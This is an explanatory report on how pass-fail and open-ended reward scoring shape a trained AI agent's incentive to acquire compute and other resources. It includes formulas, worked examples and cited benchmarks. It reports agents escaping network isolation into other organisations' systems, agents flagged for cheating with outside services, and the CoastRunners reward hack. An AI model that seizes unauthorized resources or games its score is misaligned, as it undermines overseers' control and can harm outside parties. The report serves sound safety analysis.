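# Open-ended scores and pass-fail tasks: how the scoring of a task changes an agent's incentive to acquire resources

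## Tasks, scores and resources in the training of AI agents

Developers train AI agents by setting them tasks and scoring the results. Some scores are pass-fail, such as whether the agent fixed a bug. Others keep rising as the work improves, such as how fast a program runs or how much money a business makes. Agents use resources for both kinds of task, meaning computing power, data, time, money, tool calls, accounts and access rights, and the people who set the task normally decide how much of each an agent may use. More resources often improve the result, so the choice of score affects how much an agent can gain by acquiring more, including resources that nobody has authorized it to use.

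### How an agent earns a reward

An agent is a language model with tools. It can run commands, edit files or look things up, then read the results and use them to choose its next step, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. Software called a harness passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. A test of an agent is therefore a test of the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

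An episode is one attempt at a task. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an episode for an agent that repairs software. The agent starts with a description of the bug and a snapshot of the code. At each step it produces some reasoning and an action, then receives the result, such as an error message. The episode ends when the agent submits its edits to the code, called a patch.

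A grader then turns the agent's work into a number, called the reward. The grader is usually a program, but it can be another model or a person. A careful grader checks the outcome and ignores the agent's own account of it. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

Reinforcement learning uses these numbers to change the model. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, describes a loop that samples several responses to the same prompt, grades each one, and adjusts the model's weights (the stored numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The result is a policy, the rule by which the model chooses its actions. The exact update rule differs from method to method, but all of them need scores that vary.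 OpenAI warns that the technique doesn't work on a task where the model already gets the lowest or the highest possible score every time.

Developers run this loop on a large scale. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that the coding model Qwen3-Coder trained in 20,000 environments at once, and that another system, DeepSWE, received a reward only for verified completion of the task. Such a reward doesn't identify which actions helped. The actions a model took in successful episodes tend to become more frequent, including fetching extra data or starting extra processes if it did those things.

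### Two tasks, followed to the end

The first task is to fix a bug from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from public code repositories, each with tests that show whether a fix works. Developers use SWE-bench both to measure agents and to train them. The training set-up in *What Broke & Why* (2026) uses about 280 of these bugs. The agent types commands inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with no internet connection. When the episode ends, a verifier runs the tests. The reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

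Some of the tests fail because of the bug and must pass after the agent's fix. Others passed before and must still pass, so that the agent can't fix one thing by breaking another. Sun and colleagues note that the reward is 0 if any test fails. This is a pass-fail task, meaning that its reward has one value for success and another for failure.

An all-or-nothing reward gives an agent no credit for partial progress, which can also make training harder. In *SWE-Master* (2026), which used this kind of reward, the average reward fell and training eventually collapsed. The remedy was to force a submission and multiply the reward by a separate factor when an episode reached a limit on time, steps or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The resulting reward is not strictly pass-fail, since a success that reached a limit may earn a different amount from one that didn't. Real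 training often departs from the strict definition in small ways like this.

In the pass-fail version of the task, the agent reads the bug report, reproduces the failure, then edits and tests the code until it has a patch that passes every test, which earns a score of 1. At that point, a spare graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs and trains language models, can't raise the score, since a tidier or faster patch would also earn 1. Before the agent had a working patch, more computing power might have let it try several fixes at once, which on a difficult bug could have decided whether it earned the 1 at all.

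The second task is to make a program run as fast as possible. *INFERENCEBENCH* (2026) is a benchmark for measuring agents, not training them, but a trainer could use the same kind of score as a reward. The agent gets a language model, one H100 (a powerful Nvidia graphics processor) and two hours. By the end, it must leave a server running that answers requests to the model. The score, which has no upper limit, is how many times faster that server is than a plain baseline.

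Suppose that after fifteen minutes the agent has a working server that is three times as fast as the baseline. At the equivalent point in the repair task the agent was done, but here it is closer to the start, because a server four times as fast would score higher, and one five times as fast higher still.

A spare H100 is now worth having. Suppose that setting up and timing one configuration of the server takes ten minutes. One processor then allows twelve trials in two hours, and two processors allow twenty-four. The best of twenty-four trials can't be worse than the best of the first twelve, and it may well be better. This stays true up to the last trial that can finish before the clock stops. (These trial times are made up, but the room for improvement isn't. The best agent reached an overall speed-up of 8.08 times, while a simple automated search over settings, also with two hours, reached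 11.53.)

Even this score has a pass-fail part. The server must keep at least 95% of the baseline's accuracy on a set of exam questions, which stops an agent from gaining speed by making the model much less accurate, and it must pass a check for cheating. A run that fails either check counts as no faster than the baseline. If a run passes both, every further gain in speed adds to the score.

Nothing about bugs or speed forces these particular scores on anyone. A designer could pay for the share of tests that pass; OpenAI's graders return any value from 0 to 1 for this sort of partial credit. A designer could equally declare a program fast enough at twice its old speed and pay nothing beyond that. For agents that write GPU kernels, the small programs that run on a graphics processor, researchers have tried more than one approach. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-kernel*, give a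 reward at each turn of

$$R = C \times (1 + \text{speedup} + PR)$$

where C stands for correctness and PR is the fraction of the total running time spent in kernels that the agent generated. Take C as 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. A correct program with a speed-up of 2 and a PR of 0.5 earns 3.5; raise the speed-up to 3 and it earns 4.5; get the answer wrong and it earns nothing, however fast it is.

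*CUDA Agent* (2026) compares two rewards on the same kind of work: the raw ratio of running times, and fixed amounts for reaching set milestones. The agents produced correct programs about equally often under both, but the milestones led to faster programs, apparently because measured running times are noisy and milestones filter out some of the noise. So a designer who wants fast programs doesn't have to reward every small gain in speed. Once an agent reaches the last milestone, a spare processor can't raise its score, so the score gives it no reason to acquire one.

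### Why resources serve so many goals

Worries about machines that gather resources are older than any of these tasks. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", including one to acquire resources, and defined these as tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. The standard illustration is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It forms subgoals of getting computing power, which would help it play, and money, which would buy it chess books and tutors. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) extends the example to breaking into computers and robbing banks. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis: certain intermediate aims would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals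 in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug, whereas people file their tax returns without any drive to do so, because not filing gets in the way of other things they want. Bostrom also grants that agents that can't easily obtain resources, or turn them into something useful, may find them not worth the effort. He and Omohundro were both writing about hypothetical systems, mostly far more capable than today's, so the thesis is a reason to look for this behaviour in trained agents but not evidence that they show it.

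### Three things that "acquisition" can mean

It would be a mistake to count an agent that uses both of its allotted hours together with one that breaks into somebody else's computer, even though both acquire resources in a loose sense.

The mildest case is an agent that uses its full allowance, the amount of a resource that it has permission to use. If the rules permit eight processors and the agent starts with one, it may bring in the other seven. This may be wasteful, but it breaks no rules. *INFERENCEBENCH* is designed to encourage this. The prompt tells the agent to keep improving until the time runs out, and the harness restarts an agent that stops early.

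The agent can also ask for more resources, for example by telling the person in charge that a second H100 would help. The person can approve a larger allowance or refuse, and after a refusal the test is whether the agent keeps to the original one. Asking is very different from taking resources without permission because it leaves the decision with a human, even though the same incentive to improve its score could lead the agent to do either.

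An agent can also take more resources without permission, which is unauthorized acquisition. In *INFERENCEBENCH*, for example, agents have an internet connection, but the rules forbid them to send the model's work to an outside service. Doing so would amount to using another company's processors and presenting the result as their own server's speed. The check for cheating flagged 11 of 180 runs, or 6.1%. That is an upper limit on the number of flagged runs that involved taking resources, and the true number is probably much lower, because the check also covers offences that need no extra resources, such as returning text prepared in advance or swapping in a different model.

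When reading the evidence, it matters whether agents are using more of the resources they are allowed or stealing others, because an open-ended score could easily increase the first without increasing the second. It could also increase both.

### Incentives and dispositions

An incentive is what the scoring rewards. The incentive to acquire resources depends on how much extra reward another hour or another processor would bring to an agent that used it well. This varies with the task, the score and how far the work has progressed, and one can often work it out before any agent attempts the task. A disposition, by contrast, is what a particular trained model tends to do, given the policy it learned in training.

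Training only loosely connects the incentives that a task's scoring creates to the model's behaviour. Reinforcement can only strengthen behaviour that the model has tried, so an incentive may have no effect if the model never tries the behaviour it rewards. Models also carry habits from one task to another. A model trained to make programs run faster might keep trying to get more processors when given a simple bug to fix, even though they wouldn't raise its score on that task.

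*INFERENCEBENCH* shows how far agents' behaviour can differ from what a score rewards. The score favoured trying many different configurations, and the automated search did well by doing so, but the agents mostly didn't. Although they could list the relevant techniques, in 169 of the 180 runs they delivered a server built on the same framework, vLLM. Over two hours, they launched a median of one distinct set of vLLM options other than the default, and spent the rest of the time measuring again, making repairs and trying small adjustments. It isn't clear whether they lacked the inclination or the skill to explore. That they worked for the full two hours is also weak evidence about their disposition, because the harness wouldn't let them stop.

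Under a pass-fail score, an agent fixing a hard bug may have a very strong incentive to acquire resources until the bug is fixed, and none afterwards. A spare processor adds nothing to the score once the repair is finished. But an agent that has nearly fixed the bug has earned nothing so far, so if one more resource would let it finish, that resource is worth the entire reward.

The agent also may not know when that moment has come. In *What Broke & Why*, the verifier returns its result only at the end of the episode, so an agent with a perfect patch could still see some value in checking it before then. Bostrom wrote in a footnote that even an agent whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to count and test them again, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it cared about.

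## What makes a task bounded or open-ended

The repair task and the speed task are scored differently, but how much an agent can gain from extra resources also depends on how far it gets with the resources it already has.

### Reward, outcome and resources

Let $x$ stand for the resources an agent uses, $Y(x)$ for the best outcome it can produce with them, and $R(y)$ for the reward that an outcome $y$ earns. The most the agent can earn with $x$ is then

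$$V(x) = R(Y(x)).$$

The task's designer chooses $R$ but has little control over $Y$, which depends on the problem and the agent's skill.

More resources can't lower $V$ as long as the agent is free to leave them unused. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that new options can't reduce the best expected result an agent could attain if it keeps all its old options, at their old value and with no added penalty. New options may not improve that result either, and a trained model may fail to use them well. So $V$ either rises or stays flat as resources grow, and a task is bounded when $V$ has stopped rising by the time the agent reaches its allowance.

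Let $V(A)$ be the highest reward an agent can earn within its resource allowance $A$, and let $V^*$ be the highest it could earn with any amount of resources. A task is bounded if $V(A) = V^*$, and open-ended if its score is graded and $V(A) < V^*$. The allowance can be changed without changing the score, and *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) includes an experiment on pairs of tasks that differ only in their allowance. Whether a task is bounded also depends on the agent. A strong model may reach the top score within an allowance that gets a weaker model only halfway, so the same task can be open-ended for one model and bounded for its successor.

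Whether a task is bounded or open-ended depends on the environment as well as on $R$. The textbook page *Designing Agents* gives the example of a robot that should take out as much trash as possible. A house contains only so much trash, so once the bins are empty, a second robot adds nothing unless the robots start making more trash.

*FrontierSmith* (He, Mang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns programming problems with known solutions into open-ended ones for training. In one example, only $Y$ changes. The original problem is to connect all the points in a network at the lowest total cost. The cost is a graded quantity, but a quick, simple method finds the best possible answer, so the task is bounded. The open-ended version keeps the same goal but limits how many links may meet at each point. Finding the exact best answer then becomes infeasible on a large network. Different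 methods give answers of different quality, and an agent with more computing time can try more of them.

If $V$ is an expected reward and success is never quite certain, hardly any task is bounded in the strict sense of this definition. Arbital, a wiki on AI alignment, has an example of the problem. Its page *Task (AI goal)* gives an older, similar definition of a task as a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible with limited effort, in limited space and time. In the page's example, a broomstick has to fill a cauldron, and its utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full and 0 otherwise. Even so, the broomstick, like Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips, can never be completely certain that it has finished, so another bucket always raises its expected utility a little. In practice, "bounded" has to include tasks where the remaining gain is negligible, and how small a gain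 an agent will ignore depends on the agent.

### Four distinctions that are easy to confuse

Calling a task open-ended can mean several things. Its score may take many values instead of two. For example, a bug fix earns 0 or 1, while a test of 500 questions has 501 possible results. The score may have no maximum, as with a speed-up, or it may have a maximum that the agent can't reach with its allowance. Or the score may be relative, so that the reward for a piece of work depends on what rivals have done or on the agent's own previous best.

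These come apart. He and colleagues' scoring programs, for instance, commonly return a number between 0 and 1, which looks like a scale with a maximum. For a cost $c$ that the agent should make as low as possible, and a baseline cost $b$, their formula comes to

$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{c}{b}\right).$$

If the baseline costs 100, a solution that costs 50 scores 0.5, one that costs 25 scores 0.75 and one that costs 10 scores 0.9. The scale has an upper limit of 1, but no solution reaches it because that would require a cost of zero and the formula assumes that costs are positive.

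An agent's incentive to acquire resources depends most on whether it can reach the maximum score with the resources it is allowed. Suppose an agent is allowed eight hours on the 500-question test, which is enough to score 70%, and would score 80% with sixteen hours. The designer could reward the result in several ways.

| Reward | After 8 hours (the allowance) | After 16 hours | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
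| Percentage correct | 70 | 80 | Open-ended |
| Percentage correct, capped at 60 | 60 | 60 | Bounded |
| 1 for reaching 60%, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | Bounded |
| 1 for reaching 75%, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | Pass-fail, out of reach |

All four rewards have a maximum, so a maximum can't show whether the agent would gain from eight more hours. The number of possible values can't show this either, because the agent can gain by overrunning under both the plain percentage, which is graded, and the 75% pass mark, which is not. A pass-fail task that is out of reach is neither bounded nor open-ended under the definitions above, and pass-fail scoring alone does not make it safe.

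A designer can make a task bounded by raising the agent's resource allowance if the score has a maximum and enough resources would let the agent reach it. If the score has no maximum and the work keeps improving with more resources, no allowance is large enough, and the designer has to change the scoring.

The highest achievable score may be below the top of the scale. Some of the 500 questions may have wrong answers in the key, in which case 100% may be out of everyone's reach. *FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 156 computer science problems, includes a task to write a program that packs block shapes into the smallest possible grid. The score is the share of the grid that the shapes cover. A human expert reached 87% and the model GPT-5 reached 47%. The shapes may not fit together well enough to reach 100%, and nobody knows the highest score possible. If the best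 possible packing covers 88%, more computing power could gain the expert at most one point, but the expert has no way of knowing that. An agent in the same position could keep gathering resources for a long time to gain that point.

He and colleagues include this ignorance in their definition. They call a problem open-ended if it has a continuous measure of quality and nobody can efficiently certify the best answer at scale. Their definition usually covers the same tasks as the one used here, but if an agent has found the best answer and can't prove it is the best, its task is open-ended under their definition and bounded under this report's.

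Mang and colleagues also set limits on time and memory. A program that exceeds them scores nothing, and running faster than the limit requires earns no extra points unless a problem specifies otherwise. They say this ensures that higher scores come from better strategies and not from excessive computing. That is true of the program an agent submits, but the limits don't cover the computing used to write it, so another thousand trial runs might still turn up a denser packing. Mang and colleagues also found that larger reasoning budgets brought diminishing returns on the hardest problems, so even on an open-ended task, an agent can gain little from more of a particular resource.

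### Some harder cases

Winning a game of chess has a two-valued reward if we ignore draws, but $Y$ depends on the opponent. Against a beginner, an ordinary phone is enough and the task is bounded. Against a strong program on a large computer, the agent's allowance may be too small, and if the opponent adds a processor whenever the agent does, there may be no amount that is enough. Omohundro's imagined chess robot would have little use for extra computing power if its goal were to win one game against a weak player. More computing power is useful to it because its goal is to play as well as possible.

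Proving a theorem is a pass-fail task, because a proof checker either accepts the proof or rejects it. Whether the task is bounded depends on the theorem and the budget. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. An AI system gets one attempt at each, with $300 and 72 hours, to prove or disprove it in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%) and failed to solve the other 66 within those limits. By late October, Epoch AI (2026), the research organisation behind the benchmark, listed 17 of the 68 as solved, with or without AI. So at least some of the problems GPT-6 Astra missed were solvable, though this doesn't tell us whether more money would have helped it solve them.

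A reward can also have both a bounded part and an open-ended part, like the accuracy check and the speed score in *INFERENCEBENCH*. The whole reward is open-ended as long as the agent can still improve at least one open-ended part.

"Finish the job as fast as possible" works the same way. Even if the job is easy and the agent can finish it well within its allowance, a second processor that halves the time still raises the reward. "Finish the job by five o'clock" would be bounded for any agent that can comfortably do so. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model in the shortest time, combines a pass-fail check on the model's quality with a graded score for time. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, calculated how a prize fund would be divided among the contest's 91 recorded steps. If each second saved earned the same amount, the first ten steps would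 receive 85% of the money. If the reward followed the logarithm of the time, so that equal percentage savings earned equal amounts, they would receive 43%. Both rewards are open-ended, but late improvements can earn much more under the logarithmic one.

### Scores that depend on rivals or on past results

On a leaderboard, the reward for an agent's work depends on how well others do. *ALE-Bench* (2025) ranks programs by their scores on routing and scheduling problems for which nobody knows the best answer. If only first place won a prize, the task would be pass-fail, but the agent's rivals would set the pass mark and could raise it at any time by using more resources. An agent with enough resources to win today may therefore need more next week. The task is bounded for a leader with a very large margin, but only while that margin lasts.

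Competition between AI companies suggests how valuable resources can be under this kind of scoring. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, and identified 27 variants that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4. Companies could choose which results to make public, so each additional variant gave them another chance at a high score. The paper estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received around a fifth of the Arena's data, and that even limited extra data could bring relative gains of up to 112% on a related test. However, the paper studied companies rather than agents, and it has no comparison group of companies under an absolute score, so it is better evidence of the value of extra attempts and data than of how the ranking affected behavior.

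An agent can also compete with its own past results. In autoresearch, as Zanolini and Le describe it, an AI agent edits code, runs it, measures a score and keeps the edit only if the score improved. Each round is pass-fail, but every success raises the standard for the next round, and the agent can continue as long as improvement is possible.

Whether the total reward is open-ended then depends on how the designer pays for the rounds. Zanolini and Le favour fixing a price curve $\Phi$ in advance and paying each improvement for the rise it makes along the curve. If the score goes from $s_0$ through a series of improvements to $s_n$, the payments add up to

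$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left[\Phi(s_k) - \Phi(s_{k-1})\right] = \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so the total depends only on where the work started and ended. Paying for progress in this way is therefore equivalent to paying for an absolute score. The task is bounded if the agent can reach the top of the curve with its allowance. If there is no natural target and the price per unit is constant, Zanolini and Le recommend that the sponsor set a target or cap the curve.

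When an agent earns a fixed bonus for each improvement, its total grows with the number of improvements. An agent that cuts one improvement into ten pieces earns nine extra bonuses for the same progress. Noise makes this worse. When Zanolini and Le compared single training runs, a change that only renamed a variable passed as an improvement 8 times out of 20. Under such a check, an agent that has run out of ideas can still earn more by buying more attempts. As a partial remedy for machine-learning competitions, *The Ladder* (2015) proposed releasing a new score only when it beats the participant's previous best by a statistically significant margin.

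### The CoastRunners boat race

An agent trained on a video game in 2016 showed what can happen when people's aim is bounded but the score is open-ended. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the game, CoastRunners, in which boats race around a course. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. Speed is a matter of degree and rank depends on the other boats, but the core of the aim is bounded because a boat that has crossed the line has finished. The game, however, gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race.

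The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It scored about 20% more on average than human players, even though it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way.

The resource here is time on the water. If each target had appeared only once, the score would have had a maximum, and the agent would have had to travel the course to reach it. Because the targets came back, the agent could earn more points with each lap of the lagoon for as long as the game ran. If the only reward had been 1 point for crossing the finish line, those laps would have earned nothing. That reward might also have been much harder to learn from, since a boat that starts out steering more or less at random may never reach the line.

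The agent used only the time the game gave it and took no unauthorized resources. CoastRunners is good evidence that training can teach an agent to pursue an open-ended score at the expense of the bounded aim it was meant to measure, but it isn't evidence about unauthorized acquisition.

### Repetition and thresholds

Hitting a target in CoastRunners is a pass-fail event, but the score was open-ended because the agent could hit targets repeatedly and the points added up. The instruction "solve as many as you can" makes any pass-fail task open-ended in the same way. An agent asked to solve a single Erdős problem has nothing left to gain once it has found a proof. If its reward is the number of problems it solves out of 68, it still has 67 to solve after the first proof, and current models can get nowhere near solving them all within the allowance.

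Repetition has this effect on acquisition only if the agent can carry resources from one problem to the next. In the usual training on software bugs, each attempt is a separate episode, so a processor left over from one bug can't be used on the next. Adamczewski and Bloom's budget of $300 for each problem separates the problems in the same way. With a single budget of $20,400 for all 68, any money saved on an easy problem could go toward a hard one.

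A threshold can make an open-ended task bounded again without changing the work itself. A designer can give credit for solving any two of the 68 problems and no extra credit for a third, or accept any packing that covers 45% of the grid. The task is then bounded for an agent that can reach the threshold with its allowance.

Designers can also remove a threshold, as He and colleagues do when they turn pass-fail problems into graded ones. One of their starting points is 2-SAT, which asks whether any choice of true or false for a set of variables satisfies a list of two-part conditions. The graded version has the same inputs but asks for a solution with as few true variables as possible. He and colleagues report that agents take more turns and use more tokens on these open-ended problems, much as they do on open-ended problems written by people. This is consistent with agents using more of their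 allowance when there is more to gain, but the new problems are also harder, which could explain the extra work on its own.

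## What one more unit of a resource is worth

In an open-ended task, an agent can gain from resources beyond its allowance, but the gain may be too small to be worth pursuing. The gain depends on the marginal value of the resource, which is the expected extra reward from one more unit. Researchers who study how much programs should compute before acting have used a similar quantity for decades. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that Russell and Wefald defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the program's decision minus a penalty for computing. A program should stop and act when no further computation has a positive value.

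### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that a graded score will lead an agent to acquire resources needs four premises:

1. More resources raise the expected quality of the agent's work.
2. The score keeps rising as quality rises.
3. The agent's behaviour follows the score.
4. Taking more resources costs the agent less than it gains.

This is a small-scale version of the older arguments about AI drives. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, call those arguments "intuitively compelling" but primarily philosophical. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds the objection that even if agents pursue power as a means to their goals, we can't tell from that how much they will pursue. For a scored task, the marginal value of a resource gives at least a rough answer.

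With pass-fail scoring, higher quality stops raising the score once the work reaches the pass mark. The other premises still hold. Compute improves the work as much as before and costs the same, and the agent is just as motivated by reward.

### The same work under two scores

Suppose an agent is writing a program to plan delivery routes, and a grader measures the quality of the plans. With $x$ units of compute, the quality follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a standard deviation of 5 and a mean of

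$$m(x) = 50 + 10\log_2 x.$$

One unit of compute gives an average quality of 50, and each doubling adds 10 points. About 95% of results fall within 10 points of the average. The scale has no top, so quality can go above 100.

One designer pays a graded reward of quality divided by 100. Another pays 1 for a quality of 70 or more and 0 for anything less. The expected rewards are

$$V_{\text{graded}}(x) = 0.5 + 0.1\log_2 x$$

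$$V_{\text{pass}}(x) = \Phi\left(\frac{m(x) - 70}{5}\right) = \Phi(2\log_2 x - 4)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gives a value below $z$. (Roboticists use curves like the second one. *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (2024) describes each planning process by its probability of having succeeded after a given amount of time.)

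| Units of compute | Mean quality | Graded reward | Gain from the last doubling | Chance of passing | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.50 | | 0.00003 | |
| 2 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.477 |
| 8 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.977 | 0.477 |
| 16 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.99997 | 0.023 |

Under the graded score, every doubling adds 0.10. Under the pass mark, nearly all of the reward comes from the doublings from 2 to 4 units and from 4 to 8. Each adds 0.477, almost five times the graded gain. After 16 units, another doubling adds about 0.00003.

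So the pass mark moves the incentive towards the compute needed to reach the mark, and it limits the incentive, because all the doublings together can't add more than 1. The slopes of the two curves show where each score gives the stronger incentive:

$$V'_{\text{graded}}(x) = \frac{0.1}{x \ln 2}, \qquad V'_{\text{pass}}(x) = \frac{2\,\varphi(2\log_2 x - 4)}{x \ln 2}$$

Here $\varphi$ is the height of the same standard bell curve. The pass-fail slope is steeper when $\varphi$ is above 0.05, which happens between about 2 and 8 units of compute. An agent with 3 units gains about 0.30 from a fourth under pass-fail scoring and 0.04 under graded scoring. With 10 units, it gains about 0.002 from an eleventh under pass-fail scoring and 0.014 under graded scoring.

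### Adding a price

These gains take no account of what compute costs. *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth* (2013) draws the same line between the expected value of a computation and its net value after subtracting the cost of delay. Let each unit cost the agent $c$, measured in reward. The agent does best to buy compute until one more unit would bring in exactly what it costs, so each slope has to equal $c$. For the graded score this gives

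$$\frac{0.1}{x \ln 2} = c \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{0.144}{c}.$$

For the pass mark the condition is

$$\frac{2\,\varphi(2\log_2 x - 4)}{x \ln 2} = c,$$

which has no neat solution, though a computer finds one easily. At most prices there are two values of $x$ that satisfy it. The smaller one is the worst place to stop, since the agent has paid for compute and still has almost no chance of passing. The larger one is the best.

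| Price per unit | Best amount, graded score | Best amount, pass mark at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| 0.01 | 14.4 | 8.8 |
| 0.001 | 144 | 11.5 |
| 0.0001 | 1,443 | 14.2 |

When the price falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the best amount of compute rises tenfold under the graded score and by about 30% under the pass mark. Economists measure this response as the price elasticity of demand, which *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) defines as the relative change in the quantity demanded for a small relative change in price. Demand under the graded score has an elasticity of exactly 1, so the agent spends 0.144 on compute at every price. Under the pass mark, the average elasticity over this price cut is only about 0.12, and total spending drops from 0.088 to about 0.011. The agent spends all its savings on more compute under a graded score, but mostly keeps them once a pass mark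 is within reach.

At a price of 0.1 the order reverses, because an agent that wants to pass has to buy enough compute to get near the mark. Above about 0.15, the agent does best to buy nothing and fail. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns of a similar failure in training, where a penalty on every token can lead a model to end its response early instead of solving the problem. Problems also need responses of different lengths, so a single penalty may not suit them all. In the example, an agent with one unit of compute at a price of 0.01 loses by buying slightly more, even though it would gain a great deal by going straight to 8.8 units. A training method that improves the policy in small steps might get stuck there and never find the larger purchase.

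### Where a pass mark leaves the incentive in place

Suppose the agent is allowed 2 units and passes 2.3% of the time. Two unauthorized units would raise its pass rate to 50% but add only 0.10 to its graded score, so an agent below the pass mark has much more to gain from breaking its limit under pass-fail scoring. Agents do sometimes break limits to find a solution. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* mentions the OpenAI agents that got around network isolation and into other organisations' systems while looking for answers to their tasks.

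Some tasks require a minimum amount of a resource. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) calculates the shortest path through each level of FrozenLake, a simple grid game. No agent can win with fewer moves than that. An extra move is worth nothing if the agent still has too few, but the move that brings it to the minimum may be worth the whole reward.

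A very high pass mark can weaken or strengthen the agent's incentive to acquire compute, depending on the price. If the agent had to reach a quality of 150, it would need 1,024 units of compute for an even chance of passing. At a price of 0.001 per unit, that costs more than the reward, so the agent does best not to try. At 0.0001, its best choice is to buy nearly 2,000 units, more than the 1,443 it would buy under the graded score. When compute is cheap, a designer who sets a very high mark to be safe may therefore create a stronger incentive than the graded score would.

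The agent may also not know the pass mark. If it thinks the mark is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, work of quality $q$ passes with probability $q/100$, so its expected reward equals the graded reward. Until the quality of its work approaches 100, the agent then has the same reason to acquire compute as under the graded score, even though the actual reward is always 0 or 1. Telling the agent the mark removes the incentive that comes from this uncertainty.

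An agent that has almost certainly passed a known mark still gains a little from more compute if using it carries no penalty. Today's models do use many unpenalised tokens to little effect. *DLER* (2025), a paper from Nvidia, describes a training method that penalises long answers by cutting them off. The method shortened reasoning models' output by more than 70% and still achieved higher accuracy than all the earlier methods in the comparison. Other parts of the training changed too, so this doesn't prove that 70% of the tokens were useless, but many of them can't have helped much.

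### Does more compute improve the work?

In the example, each doubling of compute adds the same amount of quality. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) found roughly this pattern for some agents. The benchmark has 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft, with graded scores and no pass mark. The paper tested six models at time limits ranging from 1/128 of the full limit to the full limit, and every model scored higher with more time. The two GPT models gained about 5 points per doubling of the time limit throughout. For the two Claude models, the gain per doubling grew from about 2 points at the shortest limits to about 10 at the longest.

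In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) followed four agents from 100,000 tokens to 100 million on fourteen problems with graded scores. Scores aren't comparable across problems, so they converted the results into Elo ratings, which depend only on which of two solutions is better. They compared each agent with a strategy of starting afresh many times and keeping the best attempt. The best of ten attempts beats a single attempt ten times out of eleven, which corresponds to a lead of 400 Elo points. The strategy gains another 400 points each time the compute grows tenfold.

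All four agents kept improving over the whole range. Several at first gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in budget, but with the results pooled across problems, every agent was gaining less than that by the largest budgets. Assuming a constant gain per doubling may therefore somewhat overstate the benefit of very long runs. But the gain per doubling can also grow, as it did for the best human entrants when they spent more time on programming contests lasting 10 to 14 days.

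Diminishing returns, the most obvious objection to the premise that more resources improve the work, remove an agent's incentive to acquire more only if the returns fall to zero or the price never gets low enough. In the example, the second unit of compute adds 0.10 to the graded reward, while the hundred-and-first adds about 0.0014. The agent still buys the hundred-and-first unit if it costs less than that, so diminishing returns set the price at which the agent stops buying.

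The gain from one more unit of a resource sometimes falls close to zero. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that train other models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the agent's token budget. The second half, about 11 million tokens, added only 2.1 points. Cole and colleagues found a similar pattern on two of their tasks, page layout and the design of concrete buildings. The score rose by about 9 points in the second quarter of a run and 2 points in the last quarter. Another hour added half a point, with a margin of error that includes zero.

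On other tasks, even the first extra resources hardly help. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens than usual and let them submit repeatedly. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised success on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 11.7 percentage points on average, though this varied widely between models. Going from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 percentage points on the software tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, was the only one of their five main benchmarks with a graded score. A budget more than 600 times the usual one raised that score by only 0.3 points.

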